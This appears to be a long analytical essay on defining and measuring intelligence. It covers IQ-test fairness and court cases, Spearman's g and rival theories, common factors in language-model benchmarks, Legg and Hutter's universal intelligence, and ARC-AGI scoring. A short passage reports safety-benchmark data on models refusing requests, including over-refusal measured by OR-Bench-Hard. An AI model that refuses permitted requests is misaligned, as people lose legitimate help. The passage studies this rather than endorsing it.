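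To check a test item, modern test makers can match people from any two groups by total score and see whether one group still fails the item more often. They call such a difference *differential item functioning*. This method is fairer than comparing raw success rates, since an algebra question that one group fails more often may show only that the group has learned less algebra. It would probably catch an item like the one about Crisco, but it can't catch a disadvantage that affects every item equally, such as an unfamiliar dialect in all the instructions, because that also lowers the total score used for matching.

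### Rival definitions of a fair test

Once American courts and colleges began to ask whether tests were biased, statisticians tried to define fairness by comparing scores with later results. In *Test Bias* (1968), T. Anne Cleary called a test biased against a group if it consistently predicts lower results than the group's members achieve. She compared Black and white students at three colleges. At two she found no significant difference in how well test scores predicted grades, and at the third the predictions for Black students were slightly too high.

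Robert Thorndike objected in *Concepts of Culture-Fairness* (1971) that a test could meet this standard and still exclude too many members of the lower-scoring group. He wanted the share of each group that passes the test to match the share that would succeed if admitted. The same year, Richard Darlington set out four definitions of cultural fairness in *Another Look at "Cultural Fairness"* and showed that they conflict.

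A small example shows why. Suppose group A earns grades 4 points higher than group B on average. Within each group, grades and test scores both have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between them is 0.5. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) Each extra point on the test then predicts half a point in grades. The definitions require different gaps between the groups' average test scores:

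| Definition of a fair test | Required gap in test scores |
|---|---|
| Cleary: pupils with the same test score earn the same grades on average, whichever group they belong to | 8 points |
| Thorndike: the share of each group that passes the test matches the share that reaches the required grade | 4 points |
| Darlington's third definition: pupils who earn the same grade had the same test score on average | 2 points |
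| Equal averages, as Terman and Merrill arranged for the sexes | 0 points |

No test can have all four gaps unless the groups earn the same grades. The first three definitions also agree if the test predicts grades perfectly, but real tests don't come close to that.

Suppose a school uses the test with the 8-point gap and admits everyone who scores at or above group A's average. If the scores follow bell curves, it admits 50 per cent of A and 21 per cent of B. Yet 34 per cent of B would earn grades at or above A's average, so B gets fewer places than its grades would justify. The school can correct this by lowering the pass mark for B by 4 points. But it will then admit some pupils from B whose predicted grades are 2 points below those of pupils from A it turns away.

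Which of these injustices is worse depends on whether fairness is owed to each applicant or to the groups, and more data on grades will not settle that. Darlington therefore suggested dropping the phrase "cultural fairness" and having selectors state how much predicted performance they would give up to admit more people from a disadvantaged group. This seems the most honest of the proposals, though a college might be uncomfortable publishing the number.

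### *Larry P. v. Riles*

In 1971, lawyers for Black children in San Francisco sued over classes for the "educable mentally retarded". California placed pupils in these classes partly by IQ score. The classes gave less emphasis to reading and arithmetic, and a study in the city of Riverside found that fewer than one in five of the children placed in them returned to an ordinary class. Black children were about 10 per cent of the state's pupils and 25 per cent of those in the classes. Black children averaged 88 on a widely used children's IQ test, and white children averaged 103.

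Judge Robert Peckham ruled in 1979 that California could no longer use IQ tests to place Black children in these classes. Federal regulations required schools to use tests that had been "validated for the specific purpose for which they are used", and Peckham held that the state had to produce evidence of this validation. He assumed the tests worked for white children but found that nobody had shown they worked for Black children. The publishers admitted they had never systematically compared the two groups' answers item by item.

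One item on David Wechsler's intelligence test for children asked what a child should do if a smaller child of the same sex hits them. The answer key gave credit for not hitting back, which made a view about good behaviour part of the intelligence score. Black six- and seven-year-olds lost the point more than twice as often as white children. Wechsler told an interviewer that a child from Harlem who would fight back ought to get credit, but the manual stayed the same.

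Peckham also explained why he demanded more of schools than courts usually demand of employers. An employer may turn away someone who will probably do the job badly, but a school has a duty to teach even a child it expects to do badly. The state also could not prove the tests right by pointing to later results, since children in classes with little academic teaching were bound to fall behind.

Peckham's statistical argument is weaker. One study found a correlation between IQ and grades of 0.14 for 201 Black pupils and 0.25 for 430 white pupils, and Peckham concluded that the tests were less valid for Black children. With samples of that size, a difference this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Data from Riverside showed a bigger difference, 0.20 against 0.46. Thorndike, testifying for the state, accepted that prediction was somewhat worse for Black pupils but attributed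 this partly to their narrower spread of scores. A narrower spread lowers a correlation even when each extra IQ point predicts the same rise in grades, so a test can fail Peckham's standard and still pass Cleary's.

Another federal judge, John Grady, examined much the same tests in a Chicago case the following year. He judged only nine items to be biased and allowed the schools to keep using the tests alongside other evidence. A few biased items may have little effect on a total score, but Grady relied largely on his own reading of the questions, and it is hard to tell from reading a question which children will find it harder.

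In 1986 Peckham widened the California ban, and in 1988 a group of Black parents sued because they wanted their children tested. They complained that the order denied their children the full range of assessments solely because of race (Education Week, 1992). Peckham ruled in their favour, and an appeal panel upheld the decision (Education Week, 1994). Guidance from the California Department of Education now lets schools assess learning disabilities without an IQ test. For the first families, fairness had meant protection from a test that could send a child to a dead-end class. By 1988 those classes no longer existed, and other families saw the ban as discrimination.

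### What the scores predict, and why anyone cares

The best defence of IQ tests is that they predict a good deal about people's lives. *Intelligence: Knowns and Unknowns*, a 1996 report by a task force of the American Psychological Association, put the correlation between test scores and school grades at about 0.5, and the correlation with measures of job performance mostly between 0.3 and 0.5. It also found no apparent bias against Black Americans in how the tests predict later performance. The task force had no adequate explanation for the difference in average scores between Black and white Americans, and it noted that the tests leave out creativity, wisdom and practical sense.

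This counters the charge that the tests measure only test-taking skill. A correlation of 0.5 is large for psychology, and few other facts about a child predict as much, although witnesses on both sides of *Larry P.* agreed that past grades predict future grades better. Test makers also have a factual reason to prefer items that predict better, whatever they think intelligence is.

For years, personnel psychologists cited a correlation of 0.51 between general ability tests and job performance. Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered it to 0.31 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022). The share of the differences in performance that test scores account for, which is the square of the correlation, therefore drops from about 26 per cent to 10 per cent. Researchers can measure the performance only of people who were hired, and if an employer hires high scorers,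 the narrow spread of scores makes the test look less useful than it would be among all applicants. Earlier reviewers had adjusted the correlations upwards to correct for this. Sackett and colleagues argued that these reviewers had made large adjustments to many studies without good grounds, especially studies of existing staff whom the employer hadn't chosen by test score. Other psychologists replied that the new method corrects too little, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than 0.31.

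That argument does not itself depend on anyone's values, but the measure of "job performance" does, because in most of these studies it is a supervisor's rating. A supervisor who values speed and one who values patience with customers will rate the same staff differently, and the test will look more valid in one office than in the other. Grades have the same problem. Lloyd Humphreys, a psychologist who testified for California, told the court that intelligence tests measure skills "that we value in our society", and that a test of inner-city coping skills would predict other things.

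Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li note that defenders of IQ tests also cite correlations with health. The value judgment there is hardly controversial, since almost everyone wants to be healthy. Supervisors' ratings of job performance are more open to dispute. A hospital that rates nurses by how many patients they see in a shift may find that a test of quick thinking predicts those ratings well, even though patients would prefer that nurses be rated on something else.

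## General ability as a common factor in test scores

Boring pointed out that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. This holds even when the tests look as different as vocabulary and jigsaw puzzles. In *A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations*, 217 adults in Ecuador took 11 tests, and all 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive. Psychologists call this pattern the *positive manifold*. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, want psychologists to study *g*, which is what the tests have in common. Statisticians can calculate *g* from the scores, so it might offer a way to define general ability without anyone deciding which abilities are worth having.

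### Spearman's model

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904 and proposed that one underlying ability, *g*, affects performance on every test. In his model, a person's score on a test is the test's *loading* times the person's *g*, plus a part specific to that test. Scores and *g* both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the loading is the correlation between the test and *g*. The specific parts are uncorrelated with *g* and with each other, so two tests can correlate only through *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings.

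Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8, arithmetic 0.7 and jigsaw puzzles 0.6. Vocabulary then correlates with arithmetic at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and with puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic correlates with puzzles at 0.42.

Researchers start with the correlations and look for loadings that would produce them, a method called *factor analysis*. Here they can multiply the two correlations that involve vocabulary and divide by the third, which gives 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. The square root of 0.64 is 0.8, the loading of vocabulary. The 0.64 is the share of the variance (a measure of how much people's scores differ) in vocabulary that *g* accounts for. The shares for arithmetic and puzzles are 0.49 and 0.36, so *g* accounts for about half of the variance across the three tests.

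Three tests are too few to check the model, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Four tests have six correlations but only four loadings, so the model can fail to fit them.

### Other explanations of the same correlations

In 1916 another British psychologist, Godfrey Thomson, showed that such correlations can arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 10,000 small, independent components, which Thomson called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Vocabulary uses 6,400 bonds, arithmetic 4,900 and puzzles 3,600. Vocabulary and arithmetic will have about 3,136 bonds in common. Dividing that number by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900 gives their correlation, 0.56. The other two correlations are 0.48 and 0.42, the same as in Spearman's model.

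Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, *mutualism*, in 2006. Abilities may start out unrelated in early childhood and then strengthen each other. A child with a large vocabulary follows mathematics lessons more easily, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. By adulthood the scores correlate, even though the abilities had no common cause at the start. *Process overlap theory*, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, holds that different tests use overlapping sets of mental processes, especially those that control attention. Someone who can't keep the steps of a spatial puzzle in mind will fail it even with excellent spatial ability, so poor attention lowers scores on many tests.

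*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes "psychometric *g*", a statistical regularity in the scores, from "psychological *g*", a single capacity that causes it. Thomson and the supporters of the two newer theories accept the regularity in some form but deny that a single capacity causes it. *Unsocial Intelligence* points out that factor analysis alone cannot settle whether such a capacity exists, since it shows only that a common cause is one possible explanation.

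The answer affects how much the choice of tests matters. If Spearman was right, it hardly matters, because different tests measure the same general ability. If Thomson was right, *g* summarises whatever bonds the tests happen to draw on, and with very different tests it could summarise different bonds.

### One factor or several

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone argued in the 1930s that the mind has about seven "primary" abilities, such as verbal comprehension and spatial visualisation, and no need of a general one. He and Spearman's followers disagreed partly about how to describe the same numbers. Suppose a psychologist gives two verbal tests and two spatial tests. Tests of the same kind correlate at 0.6 and tests of different kinds at 0.3. Both of these sets of loadings reproduce the correlations:

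| | General ability | Verbal rather than spatial leaning | | Verbal ability | Spatial ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each verbal test | 0.67 | 0.39 | or | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Each spatial test | 0.67 | −0.39 | or | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Multiplying two tests' loadings on each factor and adding the results gives their correlation. Switching between the two descriptions is like changing the directions used on a map, where north-east and south-east describe a position as well as north and east do.

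The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould emphasised this in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981). Because *g* appears in only one of the two descriptions, he thought psychologists should not treat it as a real thing in the head, an error he called *reification*. That is a good argument against the claim that the arithmetic proves *g* exists, but it doesn't show that all descriptions are equally good.

Thurstone himself preferred loadings that tie each test to as few abilities as possible. In the example, a psychologist can achieve this by letting the two abilities correlate. Each test then has a loading of 0.77 on its own ability and zero on the other, but verbal and spatial ability correlate at 0.5. This correlation also needs explaining, so a general factor returns one level up. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 data sets and in 1993 proposed a hierarchy of this kind, with narrow skills at the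 bottom, broad abilities such as memory in the middle and *g* at the top. (It later became part of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, on which one definition of AGI relies.)

Carroll's hierarchy is a good answer to whether there is one factor or several, because it includes both. It doesn't establish what causes *g*, since Thomson's bonds would also produce a hierarchy if similar tests drew on similar bonds. It also limits how far *g* can support a neutral definition of intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li object that *g* covers only the top level, while researchers still disagree about how many broad abilities there are and what to call them.

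### Whether the choice of tests matters

In principle, the choice of tests can decide what the general factor is. Suppose mathematics tests correlate with each other at 0.8, programming tests do the same, and a mathematics test correlates with a programming test at 0.4. A battery (a set of tests that the same people take) with three mathematics tests and one programming test fits Spearman's model perfectly, with loadings of 0.89 for mathematics and 0.45 for programming. A battery with three programming tests and one mathematics test also fits perfectly, with the loadings reversed. The "general" factor is really mathematical ability in the first battery and programming ability in the second, and the two factors correlate at only 0.5. Nobody chose the weights by judging which ability was more important, but the weights still depend on someone's decision to include three tests of one kind.

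In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues tested whether different batteries of intelligence tests produce the same general factor, *g*. They used results from 436 adults who had taken three batteries based on different ideas of what to test, and calculated a separate *g* from each. The three factors correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. The statistical model removed measurement error from these correlations, so people's actual scores would agree less closely.

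Johnson and two colleagues repeated the comparison in *Still just 1 g* (2008) with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. This time the batteries had few verbal tests and many of perception and dexterity. The correlations between their general factors were at least 0.95, except for those involving the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four similar sets of pattern puzzles, where the lowest was 0.77. If abilities follow bell curves, two factors that correlate at 0.95 rank a random pair of people in opposite orders about one time in ten, and at 0.77 they do so more than one time in five. Cattell had left out verbal questions to make his test fairer across cultures, so here a judgment about fairness probably did change what the general factor measured.

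Other studies also found that *g* is stable if the battery is large and varied. *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence* (Major, 2010) describes an experiment by Robert Thorndike, who added 17 tests one at a time to six batteries of eight American air force tests. The tests' loadings in one battery typically correlated at 0.85 with their loadings in another. Major built random batteries of two, four and eight tests and concluded that small ones estimate *g* too inaccurately for theoretical research. The estimates were worst with *principal component analysis* (PCA), a simpler method that doesn't separate what tests share from what is specific to each. In the example of vocabulary, arithmetic and puzzles, PCA would attribute 66 per cent of the variance to the first component, instead of 50 per cent.

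It is also hard to say which ability is closest to *g*. Individual tests that depend most on cultural knowledge tend to have the highest *g* loadings, but *More than just 1 g* ranks reasoning about unfamiliar problems as the broad ability closest to *g*.

To test whether *g* is a product of Western culture, Warne and Burningham looked for it in places where they thought a Western product would be least likely to appear. They collected 97 sets of test results from 31 countries in Latin America, Africa and Asia. Warne's summary, on the website of a company that sells IQ tests, gives the number of people as 50,103 (Riot IQ's *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025)). The initial analysis found a single factor in 71 of the data sets. The other 26 had several factors, and in 23 of those the factors themselves shared a general factor. The first factor accounted for about 46 per cent of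 the variance on average, much as in Western studies.

These data sets are strong evidence that the positive manifold isn't limited to the West, but weaker evidence that *g* is the same ability everywhere. Johnson could compare factors because the same people had taken all the batteries, whereas each of these data sets shows only that certain tests correlate within one group.

Nearly all the batteries also belong to one tradition. UVU, the Utah university where Warne worked, described the tasks as both traditional and nontraditional, but most intelligence tests consist of short problems that have a right answer and that a person solves alone. Test makers often drop questions that don't correlate with the rest. The stability of *g* therefore shows that the choice among tests of this kind makes little difference, provided there are enough of them. It doesn't show what would happen if psychologists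 added tests of calming a frightened patient or judging when a field is ready to harvest. Those skills might correlate with the others, in which case *g* would be even more general. If they didn't, psychologists would have to decide whether to exclude them as not really mental abilities or admit that *g* is less general than its name suggests, and correlations alone couldn't settle that choice. Fradera notes in an article for the British Psychological Society that even Warne and Burningham doubt people will ever agree worldwide on what "intelligence" means.

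### A common factor among language models

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM. It found three factors instead of one and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting words. The sample was small and the three factors fitted the data poorly, though a second statistical method produced much the same factors.

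In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a stronger general factor than is found in people. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and the factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent. But three of the tests, all of factual knowledge, correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were close to being a single test. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac had also removed questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of the same test. They avoided the word "intelligence" and called the factor "artificial general ability", because it might reflect learned knowledge more than an ability to handle new problems.

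Newer studies of general benchmarks also tend to find one large factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), it accounted for 75 per cent of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), which also kept two smaller factors, it accounted for almost 70 per cent. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) instead divides performance into a larger number of stable skills. A large factor can mean that the models have a general ability, or that benchmark makers keep testing the same thing. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* draws both conclusions and proposes new tests of more basic mental skills.

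A common factor need not reflect reasoning or knowledge. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models in six areas of creativity and found that one factor explained 81.5 per cent of the variance in their scores. After the researchers adjusted for the models' reasoning ability, it still explained 76.8 per cent. They took this as evidence of a separate creative ability, but the adjustment wouldn't remove other advantages some models have, such as better training in writing.

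Safety benchmark scores, however, did not fit a single factor well in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covered 134 models and eight benchmarks. One factor accounted for only 47 per cent of the variance, while three accounted for 77 per cent. Models that refused more requests did better on several benchmarks and worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which in effect penalises strict refusal. Anyone who wanted a single score for "safety" would first have to decide whether a cautious refusal is a success or a failure, whereas on most human intelligence tests everyone agrees which answers are better.

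### Why good models are good at many things

Phones with better cameras usually have brighter screens and more memory, because manufacturers put better parts of every kind into expensive phones. The correlation doesn't show that phones have a general ability that improves all three. Language models are also products, and several features of how companies make them could likewise produce a general factor in their test scores.

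Model size is probably part of the explanation for the common factor, but not all of it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, studied 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after adjusting for the models' number of parameters (the values set during training). A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which Kearns considers a proxy for size. That conclusion seems too strong, because a correlation of 0.48 is still as high as the average between tests in humans. The dominant factor also split into several when Kearns assumed that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, even before size was included in the analysis.

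Test scores also correlate because of progress over time, since newer models are better at almost everything. Krakauer used PCA on the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, or 77 per cent after Krakauer adjusted for release dates. Krakauer also reports that the share fell from 92 per cent for models from 2023 to early 2024 to 77 per cent for models from mid-2024, and attributes the fall to growing specialisation. This is weak evidence, because each group had only seven models.

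Krakauer also subtracts the general component from the scores and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as trade-offs between abilities and a further sign of specialisation, but the subtraction alone would produce almost the same result. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the general component, so removing it was nearly the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on another, and with five benchmarks this makes the average correlation about −0.25 even without real trade-offs.

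Models also train on much of the same internet text, so a model that learns more from it can improve in history and medicine at once. Developers know which benchmarks their customers and rivals will look at. A company that wants high scores in mathematics, programming and science can pay for training data in all three, and a company with less money will lag in all three. The three scores would then correlate even if the skills had nothing in common inside the model.

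The factor can still be a useful summary, and single-number scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index depend on scores rising together. But it is a poor candidate for a value-free definition of general ability in machines. If scores correlate partly because developers decided that mathematics, programming and science were all worth funding, the factor reflects that decision, even if the statistician who calculates it makes no judgment about which abilities matter.

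The result also depends on which systems are in the sample. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models and cut them to 591 because many were near copies. This was sensible, but there is no standard rule for doing it. They studied only language models. A chess engine or a program that predicts the shapes of proteins would score close to zero on all 12 of their tests, and the language models would do badly at chess or protein prediction. If researchers added enough of these specialized programs to the sample, along with tests of what they do, many of the correlations would turn negative.

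## Mathematical definitions of intelligence and the tests built on them

The common factor in AI test scores depends on which tests and systems researchers include. A measure that included every possible test and applied to any system could avoid this. Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to define one in *Universal Intelligence*. They wanted a single measure for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, with no bias towards particular senses, goals or hardware. IQ was unsuitable because it only places a person within a group, and for machines the group would change with every advance in technology. Legg and Hutter also noted that cultures emphasise different abilities, and they expected to face the same problem of how to weight abilities in their own definition.

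### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence and reduced them to one idea, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. As a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

- π (pi) is the agent. Mathematically, it is a rule that picks an action for every possible history of what the agent has done and seen.
- ν (nu) is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. After each action, the agent receives an observation and a reward.
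- V(π, ν) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(ν) is the environment's complexity, which means the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(ν)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.
- Σ (sigma) means adding up the results for all computable environments, the ones a computer could simulate. Υ (upsilon) is the total, the agent's intelligence.

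There are infinitely many environments, so their weights can't all be equal and have to shrink. Legg and Hutter gave more complex environments less weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They pointed out that people who test human intelligence rely on it too. In Raven's progressive matrices, a test made of sequences of shapes, the right answer is the one that continues the simplest pattern.

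Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. But the formula might still define what practical tests should approximate.

But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. One language can sort a list with a single built-in command, while another needs ten lines. To give K a definite value, somebody has to choose a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that can run any program but has its own built-in instructions.

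Suppose an environment called Echo rewards an agent for repeating the last signal, and another called Switch rewards it for giving the opposite signal. Agent A earns 0.9 in Echo and 0.2 in Switch. Agent B earns 0.3 and 0.8. They do equally well everywhere else, so only these two environments affect which one ranks higher. On machine 1, copying a signal is a built-in instruction, so Echo takes 2 bits and Switch takes 4. On machine 2, reversing a signal is built in, and the lengths are the other way round. (Real programs would be much longer, but only the difference in length matters here.)

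| | Weight of Echo | Weight of Switch | A's score from both | B's score from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.238 | 0.125 |
| Machine 2 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.106 | 0.219 |

A is more intelligent on machine 1 and B is more intelligent on machine 2, although neither agent has changed.

Mathematicians usually answer worries about the reference machine by pointing out that any such machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines changes K by at most the translator's length. This answer works well enough for predicting a long sequence, where a change of machine adds only a limited number of errors. It doesn't help with ranking agents, because even a 20-bit translator allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of about a million.

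### What Leike and Hutter proved

Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how bad the dependence on the reference machine can get. The paper studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score, but that no computer could run. AIXI uses the same kind of weights to guess which environment it is in, so it needs a reference machine too.

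Strictly, the theorems are about *universal priors*, sets of weights that give every environment a positive share and add up to no more than 1. A reference machine determines one such set. Leike and Hutter proved the following:

- Whatever machine the scoring uses, there is another machine such that an AIXI built on it scores as close as one likes to the lowest possible score.
- For any AIXI, there is a scoring machine on which it gets almost 0 while the best agents get almost 1.
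- For any agent that a computer could run, there is a scoring machine on which it comes as close as one likes to the highest possible score. This includes an agent that does nothing.
- If only a fixed number of steps counts, there is a machine on which all agents have the same score.

The short proof of the second result uses an environment that gives zero reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and full reward forever otherwise. The proof assigns this environment nearly all of the total weight.

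Leike and Hutter also proved that whenever one agent does better than another in some computable environment, there is another computable environment where it does worse. So no agent beats another on every test. If one did, the weights wouldn't affect their order. One can construct the second environment by starting from a situation in which the two agents act differently and, from then on, rewarding the choice of the agent that did worse in the first.

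Leike and Hutter concluded that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective". That goes further than their theorems, which show that bad machines exist but not that every reasonable machine gives a different ranking. They call the machines in their proofs unnatural. Perhaps all natural machines would rank most agents the same way, but nobody has managed to say what makes a machine natural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to do so by looking for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they can simulate one another, but no such distribution exists.

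Requiring short translators to and from some ordinary machine still leaves somebody to pick the ordinary machine, and it may not even exclude bad machines. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that makes AIXI follow a fixed policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some minimum. If the minimum is 1 per cent of the highest reward, ordinary programs need only 7 extra bits to run on that machine. The translator in the other direction has to include the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" adds very little to its length.

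### Whether the choice of machine is a value judgment

The choice of machine is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, since nobody has a good reason to prefer one ordinary machine to another. But switching machines can reverse a ranking, whereas switching temperature scales never changes which of two days is warmer.

Choosing a machine for the ranking it gives is a value judgment. Without looking at how it works, most people would reject a machine that ranks doing nothing near the top, because they already think doing nothing isn't intelligent. They are then using their view of intelligence to choose the weights, so the formula can't independently support that view.

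An engineer could also choose a reference machine for factual reasons, much as a company can weight tests by the work it does. To evaluate a warehouse robot, the engineer would choose a machine on which warehouse-like environments have short programs. But the result would no longer be a universal measure.

The formula does avoid one kind of value judgment, about which goals are worth having. The rewards come from each environment rather than from the agent, and the sum includes environments that reward kindness, cruelty or standing still. Legg and Hutter took the idea of external rewards from animal research, where researchers guide a rat with food because they can't explain the experiment to it.

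An agent that pursues its own goals does badly on such a measure, however clever it is. Leike and Hutter mention a variant of AIXI that tries to minimize its reward. It is just as hard to build as AIXI, since it has to understand every environment equally well, but it gets the lowest possible score. The measure therefore combines the ability to achieve goals with a willingness to pursue the goals the agent is given.

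### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks go beyond them. Developers can make a system very skilled at a single task by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge, as they did with the board game Go, so skill alone is weak evidence of how the system will handle something new.

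In simplified form, each task's contribution to a system's intelligence under Chollet's definition is the difficulty of generalising to the task, divided by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and experience. Suppose systems A and B learn a new card game equally well. Both start with 100 units of relevant knowledge, but A needs 100 units of experience and B needs 900. A is five times as intelligent on this task. If it turns out that A's designers had built in another 800 units of knowledge about card games, A and B are equal. Chollet measures these quantities by program length, so exact values again depend on a reference machine. The full formula also weights each task by its importance, which leaves an explicit place for a value judgment.

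To turn the definition into a test, Chollet let test-takers start with "core knowledge", which some developmental psychologists think people have from birth or acquire very early. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists its parts as a sense of objects that persist and collide, basic geometry, basic physics such as gravity and bouncing, and the recognition that some things act with a purpose. The designers avoid letters, numbers, pictures of keys and even green for "go". Relying on core knowledge removes the unfairness of the Army question about Crisco, since all human test-takers have seen objects collide. But core knowledge was chosen with humans in mind, and there is no particular reason for a machine to start with it.

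The range of tasks is also limited to what humans can learn. The foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop started in 2024, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It justifies this by saying that humans are the only proof that general intelligence is possible. That is a good reason to learn from people, but not to leave out skills they can't acquire, such as predicting protein shapes at a glance.

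Chollet's preference for efficiency over skill rests partly on the factual claim that a system that learns quickly should cope better with unfamiliar problems. It is also a value judgment. A hospital, for example, would prefer a program that reads scans almost perfectly after a billion examples to one that reads them fairly well after ten.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

Chollet published the first test, ARC-AGI-1, with his definition of intelligence. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the tasks, and the best in 2024 solved 53.5 per cent. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but takes people about 300 seconds per task instead of 30. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*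 that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that four leading AI companies published ARC-AGI scores with their models in 2025. Chollet's view of what matters therefore probably influences what they work on.

Part of the progress may come from practice, as the foundation suspects that developers have, deliberately or not, trained models on large numbers of similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's own numbering of colours in its reasoning, although nobody had given it that information. Chollet's definition would count such training as experience and lower the intelligence score, but the benchmark score doesn't adjust for it. The designers can only try to make the tasks so unfamiliar that training hardly helps.

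ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo or click. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and reach it, over levels that get harder.

### The scoring rule and the human baseline

A player could be efficient with time, computation, data or risk. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes its choice to count only actions in the game as an "opinionated decision". Under this measure, a model that reasons for an hour before pressing a key has used one action.

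ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* scores each completed level by dividing the human baseline by the number of actions the AI took and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 scores 100 per cent, one that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. An AI that beats the baseline can get at most 115 per cent for a level. (The equation in the paper applies this cap before squaring, which would allow 132 per cent.) The score for a game is an average of its level scores in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final score is the plain average over all games.

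Suppose an AI plays a game with five levels. It matches the human baseline on the first two, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the next two, and never finishes the fifth. Its score depends heavily on the formula:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Share of levels completed | 80% |
| Average efficiency, equal weights | 60% |
| Average efficiency, later levels weighted more | 43.3% |
| Later levels weighted more and efficiency squared (ARC Prize's rule) | 31.7% |

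The designers give reasons for each step. Early levels serve as a tutorial, and players can sometimes pass them by chance. The designers thought 50 per cent was too generous for a player who needed twice as many actions as a human, so they square the score, which lowers it to 25 per cent. How much credit such a player deserves is a value judgment, since no fact about the games makes either score more accurate.

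ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summed up the first results as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The two figures measure different things. About ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and the designers kept a game if at least two testers solved it completely. The 100 per cent therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person solved them all. The results table in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows that participants completed 145 of 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on those games under the official rule.

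The baseline for each level is the median player, counting only those who completed it, or the slower of the two middle players if the number is even. The baseline was originally the second-best player, but the foundation changed it because a single lucky run could set the standard for a level. This change and the increase in the cap from 100 to 115 per cent together raised scores by only about half a point.

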